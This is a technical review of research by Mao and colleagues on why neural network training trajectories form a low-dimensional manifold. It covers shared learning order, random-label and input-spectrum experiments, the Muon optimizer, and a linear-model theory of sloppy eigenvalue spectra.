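Mao and colleagues suggest that, with better training methods, small networks might match the test error of large ones. They point to pruning, which removes weights from a network, and distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". If small and large networks follow the same path, better training might be enough to move a small network that stops early further along it.

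The shared path is weak evidence that a small network can make the predictions a large one reaches further along. None of the methods in the experiment closed the gap between small and large networks for most networks. Three quarters of the small ResNets had test errors of 12.5% or more, while three quarters of the large ones had errors of 11.2% or less. Vyas and colleagues similarly found that averaging the outputs of many narrow networks gave better results than a single narrow network but worse results than a single wide one, so the narrow networks' disadvantage was not just random variation.

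*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on distillation, using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights as students and teachers. If a suitable teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient than ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grew with the size of the student. With enough data or computation for both methods, distillation could not reach a lower loss than ordinary training. Beyond some point, a better teacher made the student worse.

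In the formula they fitted to ordinary training, the loss is

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters except S are positive constants. Even with unlimited data, the term with S remains, so a smaller model levels off at a higher loss. If image classifiers behave in the same way, better training can move a small network further along the path but can't take it as far as a large network with enough data.

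However, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and networks train on each one hundreds of times. The small ResNet's test error may therefore be well above the lowest that a network of its size could reach, and a teacher's probabilities could give it information that the labels do not contain. Distillation might narrow the gap in test error on CIFAR-10, even though the language-model results make it unlikely that training alone can remove the effect of size in general.

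## Experiments on why the paths coincide

The networks on the CIFAR-10 map differ in architecture, optimizer, regularization and size, so their paths probably coincide because of something they share. They may learn the images in the same order. They also all start near ignorance, learn from photographs and use some form of gradient descent.

An explanation has to cover both why the checkpoints need few dimensions and why the runs stay close together at equal progress. The imaginary networks that learn the images one at a time, each in its own random order, are an extreme example of how the first can hold without the second. With 2,296 of these networks and checkpoints spread evenly over the number of images learned, a single axis would explain about 97% of the stress, because every network goes from ignorance to truth. However, that axis would preserve only a third of the pairwise distance.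 These networks would also be much further apart at equal progress than the real ones are.

A set of training runs can look low-dimensional just because the runs start and end at the same points. For their paths to stay close together in between, the networks also have to learn roughly the same things at the same stage of training.

### Do networks learn the same images first?

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) tested this image by image. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random weights and recorded which images each copy classified correctly during training. From the first few epochs onwards, most images were classified correctly by nearly all the copies or by nearly none. If copies with 60% accuracy had learned independently, about 60% of them would have classified a typical image correctly.

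They then gave each image an accessibility score, its average accuracy over all copies and epochs. An image that networks learn early has a high score. The table shows how well the scores from different groups of classifiers agree.

| Classifiers compared | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 13 ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
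| Small convolutional networks and AdaBoost on raw pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Small convolutional networks and AdaBoost on a trained network's features | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

Like ResNet-50, DenseNet and AlexNet are convolutional networks. AlexNet is by far the weakest of the three, with an error of 45% compared with 24% for ResNet-50. As its accuracy rose, ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet also learned, and then learned images that AlexNet did not. One would expect this order if AlexNet follows the same path but stops earlier.

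The correlations are between group averages, which agree better than individual networks do. If each network deviates independently from the common order, a correlation of 0.99 between averages of 13 networks corresponds to about 0.88 between two single networks. That is still high, but other measures of how networks treat individual images are less reproducible. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) studied which images a classifier forgets during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network on new data) and found a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs with different random seeds.

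An earlier version of that analysis showed almost no agreement because it matched images by their position in the training set, and the runs had different training sets. Matching by file name fixed the error. Any comparison of learning orders across runs needs a check that the images are matched correctly.

Studies of language models also find a shared learning order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded when models with 410 million to 13 billion weights first passed a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 (range 0.64 to 0.93). The correlation dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, because a weak model can reach such a threshold while still doing the task badly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026)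 compared two models trained on different mixtures of data and found that the overall order was stable, but the exact order was less certain for examples learned later.

### When the common order disappears

A shared order is not inevitable. Hacohen and colleagues found three cases in which networks of a single architecture learned their training data in different orders:

- artificial images of coloured stripes, in 12 overlapping classes
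- points drawn from two largely overlapping Gaussian distributions
- photographs of small mammals with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize.

The common order therefore depends on something in the data, but the AdaBoost results suggest that the data alone do not determine it. AdaBoost adds simple classifiers one at a time, training each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It eventually classified many of the same CIFAR-10 images correctly as the networks did, but it learned them in a different order. The common order does not seem to require the nonlinear operations that make deep networks powerful, however. Networks without these operations still learned the same photographs first as one another, and ordinary networks also learned those photographs before others.

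One explanation is that networks learn simple statistics first. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, summarizes evidence that networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the class averages, then correlations, and later more complicated patterns. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar progression in language models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they report that the predictions of three kinds of model tracked the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training went on.

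But *Position* also warns that networks may just be biased toward frequent patterns, which are often simple in natural data. Hacohen and colleagues found that the same image could be easy to learn in one dataset and hard in another.

### What the four-point map can and cannot show

Mao and colleagues also suspect that networks learn in the same order, partly because the four-point map described earlier preserved distances so well. That map was built from only ignorance, truth and two averages of checkpoints. When they rotated and shifted it to match the full map, the root-mean-square difference between the two was 0.06, compared with a distance of about 1.07 between ignorance and truth on the four-point map.

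However, the match is only weak evidence about which images the networks learn first. If the networks learned in unrelated orders, as in the extreme example, averaging many of them would give every image the same prediction. A map built from such averages would still show how many images each network had learned, but not which ones. Both this map and the full map would preserve only about a third of the pairwise distance, so they would again agree.

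The stronger evidence for a shared order is the agreement on individual images and the small distances between runs at equal progress.

### Starting from the wrong labels

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by first training networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then retraining them on the correct labels. They used three sets of random labels and ten initializations, but only one configuration, an AllCNN trained with SGD without augmentation or weight decay.

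A network that has memorized random labels is about as far from ignorance as truth is, which is 1.15. Its progress is still close to zero, because only about one label in ten is right. The geodesic from this corner of prediction space to truth does not pass near ignorance. For the tenth of the images whose random label happens to be correct, the prediction stays where it is, ½ log 10 from ignorance. For each of the others, the closest point to ignorance gives probability ½ to the old label and ½ to the correct one, which is ½ log 5 away. The geodesic therefore never comes closer to ignorance than

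$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{\log 10}{2}+\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{\log 5}{2}\approx 0.84$$

The paper gives this distance as 0.83. The real networks came much closer to ignorance, to a distance of between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the initialization. Most were less than 0.15 from networks that had started at ignorance by the time they reached a progress of 0.27 ± 0.15, typically within three epochs. They joined the usual surface at different points and along separate routes, so they did not all forget the wrong labels and then start again.

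Two configurations are also usually 0.15 apart, so the retrained networks came as close to the ordinary runs as a different kind of network would, but not necessarily as close as another run of the same kind would.

One possible reason for the detour is that networks begin by learning the best constant answer, as *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found. This answer ignores the input and matches the overall frequencies of the outputs. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so its best constant answer is ignorance. If networks that have memorized wrong labels also have this tendency, they would move towards ignorance before learning the correct labels. The retraining experiment did not test this.

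On the test images, the networks retrained from the bad start approached the usual surface in the middle of training but later left it, and they finished with higher test errors. This agrees with earlier work. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) used random labels to construct starting weights from which SGD fits the correct training labels but generalizes badly. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) used the same method to produce a network with zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. Further training with random errors added to the labels brought the network's test accuracy to within 1% of ordinary SGD's.

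A network can join the usual path on the training images without starting near ignorance (equal probability for every class), because training pushes all networks towards predicting the same labels. The starting point affects predictions for much longer on new images, where training does not force the networks to agree.

In the first stage of the experiment, the runs that learned random labels also formed a low-dimensional surface, on both training and test images. Mao and colleagues conclude that low dimension does not require learnable patterns in the labels. In experiments by Hacohen and colleagues, however, networks trained on shuffled labels did not learn images in a common order. The two studies used different networks and photographs, but together their results suggest that real runs, like the extreme example, can share a few dimensions without learning the same images first.

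### Changing the structure of the inputs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a few directions account for most of the variation between photographs. To see whether this matters, Mao and colleagues made artificial inputs with and without such a structure. They drew 5,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a Gaussian distribution in 200 dimensions, with variance

$$\lambda_i = 50\,c\,e^{-ci}$$

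in direction i. With c = 0.5, each direction has 61% of the variance of the one before, so after twenty directions there is almost nothing left. These are the sloppy inputs. With c = 0.001, the last direction still has 82% of the variance of the first, so the spectrum is nearly flat.

A random "teacher" network with one hidden layer of 50 units assigned each point to one of five classes. The researchers trained 160 "student" networks on these labels, using one or two hidden layers, two optimizers, two batch sizes, two weight-decay settings and ten initializations.

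All the students started near ignorance, and their checkpoints were effectively low-dimensional for both kinds of input. Ten axes explain 87% of the stress in this case according to the main text, but 99% according to the appendix. The 99% figure comes directly after the description of the 160 runs, so it appears to refer to them. The main text does not specify which runs produced the 87% figure, and the difference is not explained.

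Both figures are far above the score of about 3% that 160 independent random walks would get. But 160 networks that learned their examples in unrelated orders would score about 90%, so neither figure is good evidence that the students learned the same examples first.

The spectrum did affect how much the runs differed. Different configurations followed more clearly separate paths when the inputs were flat. With sloppy inputs, the paths were harder to tell apart for most of training but spread out near truth, mainly because of runs with Nesterov momentum. Mao and colleagues suggest that momentum makes the weights overshoot, which produces more varied paths when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

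### Starting from ten corners

In a further experiment, the students started from ten different corners of prediction space. The researchers created these starting points by drawing much larger initial weights than usual, so that an untrained network gave its most probable class a probability near 1 instead of about 0.2. They used only networks with one hidden layer and did 200 runs in total, whether the runs all started from one corner or were divided among several.

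When runs started from all ten corners, ten axes explained 85% of the stress for both kinds of input. This is not very surprising, because ten starting points and one shared end point define ten directions. Ten axes should therefore capture most of the differences between runs that go fairly directly from a corner to truth.

The paths the runs took are more informative. With sloppy inputs, runs from different corners quickly merged and then moved toward truth together. With flat inputs, they stayed more clearly separate. Since the corners and training method were comparable, this is fairly direct evidence that the spectrum of the inputs helps make a network's path less dependent on its starting point. But this evidence comes mostly from how the maps look rather than from measured distances between runs at equal progress.

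The results of the large-weight and random-label experiments may not be due to the starting predictions alone. Large initial weights change where a network starts in prediction space, but they can also change how it learns, because the same update alters large weights by a smaller proportion. Memorizing random labels changes the weights as well as the predictions.

Mao and colleagues also took cross-sections of the bundle, comparing the predictions of 200 networks at the start of training and again after 0.5% of the training epochs. Neither cross-section was low-dimensional for either kind of input, although the complete trajectories were. Random scatter around a shared direction of movement would give this result, as in the earlier example of random walks with a common drift. Both cross-sections come from very early in training, so they do not show whether the scatter becomes lower-dimensional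 later.

### Is gradient descent itself the cause?

AdaBoost differs from the neural networks in both its training method and its kind of model, so its different learning order is only weak evidence that gradient descent causes the networks' common order. Changing only the optimizer is a better test. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, SGD, Nesterov momentum and Adam all gave similar paths, but more recent optimizers differ more radically than these three do.

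Muon, which some developers of large language models now use, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It splits each update into independent directions and makes them all equally strong. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out what this does in a linear model trained with squared loss, using an idealized version of Muon called spectral gradient descent. Suppose that the inputs vary by an amount $s_c$ along component c, and that the weight for this component has to grow from zero to $w_c^*$. With a small step size η, the weight after t steps is

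$$w_c(t) \approx w_c^*\left(1-e^{-\eta s_c t}\right) \quad\text{for gradient descent,}$$

$$w_c(t) = \min(\eta t,\; w_c^*) \quad\text{for spectral gradient descent.}$$

Gradient descent learns the components with the most variation fastest, while the spectral method learns them all at the same rate. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and each class has its own component. When the component for the most common class is halfway to its final value, the other two are 38% and 30% of the way to theirs under gradient descent, and 57% and 65% under the spectral method. The spectral method is therefore furthest along with the rarest class. The two methods take different paths to the same final weights.

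Real networks show a similar difference. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had 20 times as many images as others. Networks trained with Muon were about as accurate on the common classes as those trained with two other optimizers, but more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a convolutional network with SGD and with Muon on the same images of handwritten digits, in which a single bright pixel also revealed the answer. With SGD, the network relied on the digit's shape for much longer before it began to use the pixel, while with Muon it used both sooner. When the researchers later made the two clues conflict, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the shape and the Muon-trained network mostly followed the pixel.

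The order of learning can therefore depend on the optimizer, and the close agreement between SGD, Nesterov momentum and Adam may not extend to every optimizer that trains a network well. These experiments used unbalanced classes or planted clues, which make differences in learning order easy to see, so they don't show how far Muon would move the CIFAR-10 paths. Placing ordinary CIFAR-10 runs trained with Muon in the existing map would test this directly.

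These results do not show that gradient descent causes the low dimension. Runs trained with Muon would still go from ignorance to truth, and the geodesic between those two points also lies mostly within the leading axes, even though no first-order optimizer follows it.

### Which causes remain entangled

Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimension to the structure of typical data and to starting training near ignorance, where a network gives every class equal probability. Their experiments make both causes plausible but don't show that either is necessary. When they removed the suspected causes one at a time, by using inputs with a flat spectrum, random labels or scattered starting points, every collection of complete runs they tried was still low-dimensional.

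The experiments also never removed all the structure from a task at once. The random labels belonged to real photographs, and the teacher labelled the flat inputs by a simple rule. A useful further experiment would train networks on flat inputs with random labels, starting from several corners, and measure both the dimension and the distance between runs at equal progress. If the dimension stayed low while the distance rose sharply, a common start or end would explain the low dimension, and structure in the data would explain why the runs normally stay close together.

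The shared order of learning describes what the networks do as they move along the path, so it is not a separate cause in the same sense, and it must itself be explained by the data and the training method. In later theoretical work, Mao and colleagues analyse when the low dimension arises in linear models, whose training runs trace a surface similar to that of deep networks.

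## The explanation worked out for linear models

Mao and colleagues' 2025 theory builds on the observation from systems biology that models with dozens of unknown parameters can make precise predictions even when the data hardly constrain any single parameter.

### Sloppy models in biology

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the plausible range of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model's predictions were precise enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of them.

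Researchers can see how this happens by calculating how much the model's output changes when the parameters change by small percentages. This gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are combinations of parameters and whose eigenvalues measure how strongly each combination affects the output. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for 17 published models with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In every model, the eigenvalues were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no gap separated the important combinations from the unimportant ones. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move over a thousand times further in the sloppiest direction than in the stiffest for the same change in output.

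These eigenvalues describe small changes around one setting of the parameters. Quinn and colleagues review evidence that the set of all predictions a model can make is often a hyper-ribbon, whose widths also shrink geometrically.

For many models, the predictions lie close to a low-dimensional set because they are smooth. Suppose a model predicts a quantity at times t between −½ and ½, and its prediction is a power series $a_0 + a_1t + a_2t^2 + \cdots$ whose coefficients all lie between −1 and 1. Dropping everything after the first ten terms changes the prediction by at most $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002. All the predictions the model can make therefore lie within 0.002 of a ten-dimensional set, even if the model has hundreds of parameters. Each further dimension halves this bound.

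### Why deep networks need a different explanation

*Geometrical structure of Neural Networks*, by Hayden, Alemi and Sethna, found hyper-ribbons in two networks trained on handwritten digits and concluded that neural networks are sloppy models too. The weights of trained networks show the pattern typical of sloppy models. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) studied a network with about 270,000 weights and found as many stiff directions as classes. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

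The smoothness argument works only for models that can produce only a narrow range of predictions, but deep networks can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues conclude that the low dimension of the training manifold must come from the task.

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, showed that the inputs of typical classification datasets are themselves sloppy, meaning that after a sharp initial drop, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a huge range. The eigenvalues of the Hessian and Fisher matrices of networks trained on these data had the same pattern. Networks trained on inputs without this structure lacked the pattern and generalized poorly. In a fully connected network with about 0.8 million weights, they counted only about 2,500 directions in weight space that mattered, or 0.3%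 of the total.

### Linear classifiers cover a similar surface

Deep networks are hard to analyse mathematically, so Mao and colleagues first checked whether much simpler models behave the same way. They trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, some directly on the pixels and others on images processed by one or two layers of a scattering transform. This transform applies filters and a simple nonlinear operation that both stay fixed during training.

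The linear classifiers did not fit all the training images, but they started near ignorance and covered a surface similar to that of the deep networks. Two InPCA axes computed from all the models explained about 71% of the stress, and axes computed from the deep networks alone explained about as much. Axes computed from the linear classifiers alone explained nearly as much when the researchers placed all the models on them, but less when they placed only the deep networks on them.

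The last comparison is the fairest, because the linear classifiers naturally fit their own axes. Part of the agreement could still arise because the runs share a start and a direction. The distances between linear and deep runs at equal progress would be better evidence. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks without nonlinear operations learn the same photographs first as ordinary networks do, which independently supports the comparison.

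### How the errors of a linear model shrink

Take N training inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_N$, each a list of d numbers, with numerical targets. A linear model with weights w predicts $w\cdot x_n$ for input n. The residual $r_n$ is the prediction minus the target, and the loss is half the average squared residual. One step of gradient descent with step size α changes the weights by

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} r_m x_m$$

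Multiplying by $x_n$ gives the change in the prediction for input n. If r is the list of all N residuals, the result for all inputs together is

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\alpha K)\,r_t, \qquad K_{nm} = \frac{x_n\cdot x_m}{N}$$

where I is the identity matrix. After t steps, $r_t=(I-\alpha K)^t r_0$. The matrix K describes how much correcting the error on one input changes the prediction for another.

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the inputs that shrinks without changing shape. If its eigenvalue is λ, each step leaves a fraction $1-\alpha\lambda$ of the pattern. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.5$, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 halves at every step, one with eigenvalue 0.1 takes about 14 steps to halve, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about 138. The inputs therefore determine how fast a linear model learns each pattern, whatever its initial weights. This is a simple version of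 a shared learning order, in which the model learns patterns across many inputs rather than one input after another.

Mao and colleagues make four further assumptions:

- The eigenvalues of K are $\lambda_i=e^{-(i-1)c}$, where c is the decay rate. A larger c means sloppier data.
- A set of true weights, drawn at random with variance $\sigma_*^2$, produces the targets without noise.
- The initial weights are random with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$.
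- There are more weights than training inputs, and the step size is below 1, so the model can eventually fit every target.

### The three parts of the spread

The next step is to apply ordinary PCA to the residuals of many runs at all of their first T steps. Residuals differ from predictions only by the fixed targets, so both give the same PCA axes. Let y be the list of targets. If we divide all targets and residuals by $\sqrt N$ to keep the formulas short, then with unlimited initializations the PCA matrix is

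$$P=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\alpha K)^t\,yy^\top(I-\alpha K)^t}_{\text{target part}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\alpha K)^{2t}K}_{\text{initialization part}}-\underbrace{\bar r\,\bar r^\top}_{\text{mean}}$$

The target part describes the single curve that a run would follow if all its weights started at zero. The initialization part describes how runs with random starting weights scatter around that curve. Subtracting the last part centers the points. In that part, $\bar r$ is the average residual over all runs and steps.

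The mean part has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Subtracting it can lower each eigenvalue of P, but never below P's next-largest eigenvalue, so the subtraction has a limited effect on the number of dimensions. The mean part can still be large. Mao and colleagues use an example with 50 inputs, a decay rate of 0.2, 50 training steps, $\sigma_*^2=2$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.1$. With a step size of 0.5, centering removes about 55% of the variance in the target part.

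### Why the target part needs few dimensions

Along pattern i, the curve in the target part is a decaying exponential, proportional to $(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^t$. Exponentials that decay at similar speeds look much alike, so mixtures of a few of them can approximate all the others. The first lemma turns this into a bound. If $\lambda^y_k$ is the k-th eigenvalue of the target part, then for odd k

$$\frac{\lambda^y_k}{\lambda^y_1}<4\rho^{-(k-1)},\qquad \rho=\exp\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2\ln(8\lambda_1/\lambda_N-4)}\right)$$

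With 50 inputs and a decay rate of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue of K is about 18,000 times the smallest, which gives ρ ≈ 1.5. The 11th eigenvalue of the target part is then at most about 6% of the first, and the 21st at most 0.1%. The factor of 4 in the bound makes it too loose to be useful for the first few eigenvalues. Mao and colleagues found that the actual eigenvalues usually fall about twice as fast as the bound, which would put the 11th near 0.1%.

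This bound doesn't depend on the targets or on the length of training, so it applies to random targets as well as meaningful ones. That fits the earlier finding that networks trained on random labels also form a low-dimensional surface. The bound also weakens the claim that the structure of the task causes the low dimensionality, since a linear model follows a low-dimensional curve towards any targets.

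### Why initialization shapes the tail

The second lemma gives the scale of the target part. At the first step, the curve is at its full distance from the targets, so the largest eigenvalue of T times the target part is at least $\|y\|^2$, the squared length of y. On average, $\|y\|^2$ is about $\sigma_*^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of K, or 11 in the example. With sloppy data, only a few patterns contribute much to $\|y\|^2$, so it can vary considerably, although Mao and colleagues describe it as concentrated around this value. In the example, its standard deviation over random draws of the true weights is about 45% of its average.

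For the initialization part, there is an exact formula. Its eigenvalues, again multiplied by T, are

$$\lambda_i^{\sigma_w}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^{2T}}{2-\alpha\lambda_i}$$

Random starting weights produce less scatter in patterns with small eigenvalues, but the model takes longer to remove it. The two effects cancel almost exactly. Each pattern the model has had time to learn contributes about $\sigma_w^2/2\alpha$, and later patterns contribute less and less. Roughly $\ln(2\alpha T)/c$ patterns contribute the full amount, so longer training makes the surface thicker.

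In the example, the plateau is at about 0.1, less than 1% of the largest target eigenvalue, and covers about 20 patterns. If the target part falls twice as fast as its bound, it drops below this level around the tenth eigenvalue. The targets therefore determine the head of the spectrum, and the initialization determines the tail.

The third lemma combines the two parts. For k up to about $\ln(2\alpha T)/c$, the eigenvalues of the target and initialization parts added together satisfy

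$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1}\le 4\rho^{-(k-1)}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\alpha\|y\|^2}$$

The proof uses Weyl's inequality, which limits each eigenvalue of a sum of two matrices to at most the matching eigenvalue of one plus the largest eigenvalue of the other. For larger k, the second term in the lemma's bound shrinks with the eigenvalues of the data, but the first stops shrinking. In the example, the bound for these larger k never falls below about 10%, although the formula above reaches 2% by the 19th eigenvalue. The lemma reproduces the shape of the spectrum (a steep head, a plateau and a falling tail) but is too loose to predict the number of dimensions.

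### Sloppier data has two opposite effects

According to the lemmas, sloppier data makes the surface thinner for the initialization part but thicker for the target part. The table shows both effects for 50 inputs after 100 steps of size 0.5.

| Decay rate c | Largest ÷ smallest eigenvalue of K | 11th eigenvalue of the target part, relative to the first | Patterns on the initialization plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
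| 0 | 1 | 0 (exact) | 50 |
| 0.1 | 134 | at most 0.3% | about 46 |
| 0.2 | 18,000 | at most 6% | about 23 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | at most 62% | about 9 |

The first row is outside the range Mao and colleagues assume, but the residual equation still applies. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the model learns every pattern at the same rate, and the curve is a straight line from the starting predictions to the targets. With sloppier data, the model learns some patterns long before others, so the curve bends through more dimensions. By contrast, the scatter from random starting weights fills all 50 dimensions when the eigenvalues are equal and is noticeable in only a few when the data is sloppy.

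Experiments with synthetic data agree with both predictions. Mao and colleagues report that when all networks started near ignorance, the first few axes explained slightly less of the stress for sloppier inputs. They attributed this to a harder optimization problem, but the bending of the target curve could also explain it. When the networks started from scattered corners of prediction space, the first three axes explained more of the stress for sloppy inputs than for flat ones.

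### Reading the phase diagram

To see when the surface is thin, Mao and colleagues calculated how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variance for many combinations of the decay rate c, the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ and the number of steps T. They call the result a phase diagram because lines of equal dimension divide it into regions.

The ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ has the clearest effect. Before centering, the ratio of the target part's total variance to the initialization part's is $\sigma_*^2/\sigma_w^2$ on average, whatever the data or the length of training. Keeping the initialization's share below 5% therefore requires $\sigma_*$ to be at least 4.4 times $\sigma_w$. Centering raises this threshold because it removes variance only from the target part. In the example, where $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ is about 4.5, centering raises the initialization's share from 5% to 10%. In the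 phase diagram, a connected region with fewer than three dimensions appears once the ratio exceeds about 9.

When the ratio is large, the surface is low-dimensional for most decay rates c and training times T. The dimension is higher along a diagonal band where the logarithm of T grows in proportion to c. As the ratio shrinks, the dimension rises first for flat data and long training, because the scatter can spread in many directions and training lasts long enough for it to appear in all of them. With sloppy data and short training, the surface can stay low-dimensional even at a smaller ratio, but the model may have learned only the easiest patterns.

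Mao and colleagues believe that most of their deep-network experiments correspond to sloppy data, small initial weights and training times short relative to the time needed to learn the slowest patterns. This is plausible for networks that start near ignorance, but they did not measure an equivalent of $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ for any deep network.

They also write that the earlier experiments found no low-dimensional surface when networks started very far from the usual initialization. But in the earlier paper, Mao and colleagues called the surface effectively low-dimensional even with ten scattered starting points. The experiments therefore support the theory's prediction about the direction of the change, but they do not support a sharp boundary between low and high dimension.

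### Random batches and weight decay

The derivation so far uses the exact gradient over all inputs. To model SGD, Mao and colleagues add random noise to each step, with variance inversely proportional to the batch size $b$. This replaces $\sigma_w^2/\alpha$ in the combined bound with $\sigma_w^2/\alpha+\alpha/b$. They then consider the common practice of increasing the step size $\alpha$ in proportion to $b$. Doubling both $\alpha$ and $b$ leaves the noise term unchanged but halves $\sigma_w^2/\alpha$, so the variance of the initial weights would have to double to keep the surface equally thick.

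The noise term should be $T\alpha/b$, because the noise in this model has a constant size and its contribution builds up over all T steps. But real SGD noise shrinks along with the residuals, and for a model that can fit every target, it disappears at the end of training. The constant-noise model therefore exaggerates how much runs scatter late in training.

For weight decay, the paper adds its strength μ to every eigenvalue of K and leaves the rest of the residual equation unchanged. The full calculation has one more term:

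$$r_{t+1}=\bigl(I-\alpha(K+\mu I)\bigr)r_t-\alpha\mu y$$

Because of the extra term, training ends before the model's predictions reach the targets. The model learns only a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ of pattern i, so it barely learns the patterns whose eigenvalues are far below μ. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which networks with weight decay ended at lower progress.

The omission also changes the conclusion about dimension. A small amount of weight decay should make the surface thinner, whereas the published bound, which adds μ to $\sigma_w^2/\alpha$, suggests that weight decay could make it thicker. If we measure each run from its new end point, the original theory applies with slightly smaller targets and a narrower range of learning speeds. With 50 inputs, a decay rate of 0.2 and μ = 0.001, the bound on the 11th eigenvalue of the target part falls from 6% to 1.6%.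 The initialization part shrinks as well.

### Several kernels as a model of several architectures

A linear model compares inputs only through the product $x_n\cdot x_m$. A kernel machine replaces this product with another measure of similarity, $k(x_n,x_m)$, which can make its predictions a nonlinear function of the inputs. The residuals follow the same equation with the new K, so the lemmas still apply. K can be sloppy even when the inputs are not. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian and the similarity falls off with distance as a Gaussian, the eigenvalues of K decay exponentially.

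Mao and colleagues use M kernels as a simple model of M architectures, and apply PCA to the runs from all the kernels together. In the bound for the target part, $\rho^{-(k-1)}$ becomes an average of similar terms with the exponent divided by M and rounded towards zero, so the eigenvalues still fall, but M times more slowly.

With six kernels, one for each architecture on CIFAR-10, the 6% bound from the example would apply to the 61st eigenvalue instead of the 11th. The example has only 50 dimensions, so the bound would hardly restrict them. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which each kernel has its own important directions.

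The argument therefore shows why a collection of architectures might need only a moderate number of dimensions, but not why they follow nearly the same path. The bound would hold equally well if six architectures each followed their own low-dimensional path, in directions unrelated to the others. Explaining a shared path would require showing that the kernels of different architectures have similar leading eigenvectors, so that the networks learn similar patterns early.

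Mao and colleagues also claim the converse, that the surface found for deep networks can be low-dimensional only if the eigenvalues of every network's effective kernel decay quickly. This does not follow from an upper bound, and the flat kernel in the first row of the table is a counterexample. If its runs all start close together, they follow nearly the same straight line and add only one dimension to the collection.

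### Where deep networks differ from the theory

Some of the theory's assumptions, such as that the model can fit every label, matter less than they seem to. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 pixels has too few weights to do this, because each image has only 3,072 pixel values and there are 50,000 training images. The part of the labels that it cannot fit stays constant during training, so it shifts all points by the same amount and doesn't affect the PCA axes.

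The loss is a more important difference. Each pattern shrinks at a constant rate under squared loss, but the patterns no longer shrink independently under cross-entropy, because its gradient depends nonlinearly on the raw outputs. The theory also uses Euclidean distances, whereas the main experiments use Bhattacharyya distances, so the closest experimental comparison is the ordinary PCA of the CIFAR-10 checkpoints, which also needed few axes.

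The theory covers only predictions on the training inputs. When a model has more weights than training inputs, some directions in weight space have no effect on the training predictions, and gradient descent never moves the weights along them. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) showed for linear models that the initial weights in these directions can affect predictions on new data however long training lasts. The same paper found that when the targets contain noise, patterns with small eigenvalues cause the worst overfitting. Mao and colleagues don't face this problem because their targets have no noise. If noise were added, the bound on the target part would still hold, because it applies to any targets, but the phase diagram would change.

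The theory differs most clearly from deep learning in assuming that K stays fixed. For a small step with squared loss, the residuals of any smooth network approximately follow $r_{t+1}=(I-\alpha K_t)r_t$, where the matrix $K_t$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a correction on one input affects the prediction for another at step t. In some very wide networks, $K_t$ hardly changes during training, so the theory is a good approximation. Researchers call this lazy learning. In rich learning, where networks learn new features, both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of $K_t$ change. The lemmas then no longer apply, because they rely on patterns that keep their shape throughout training.

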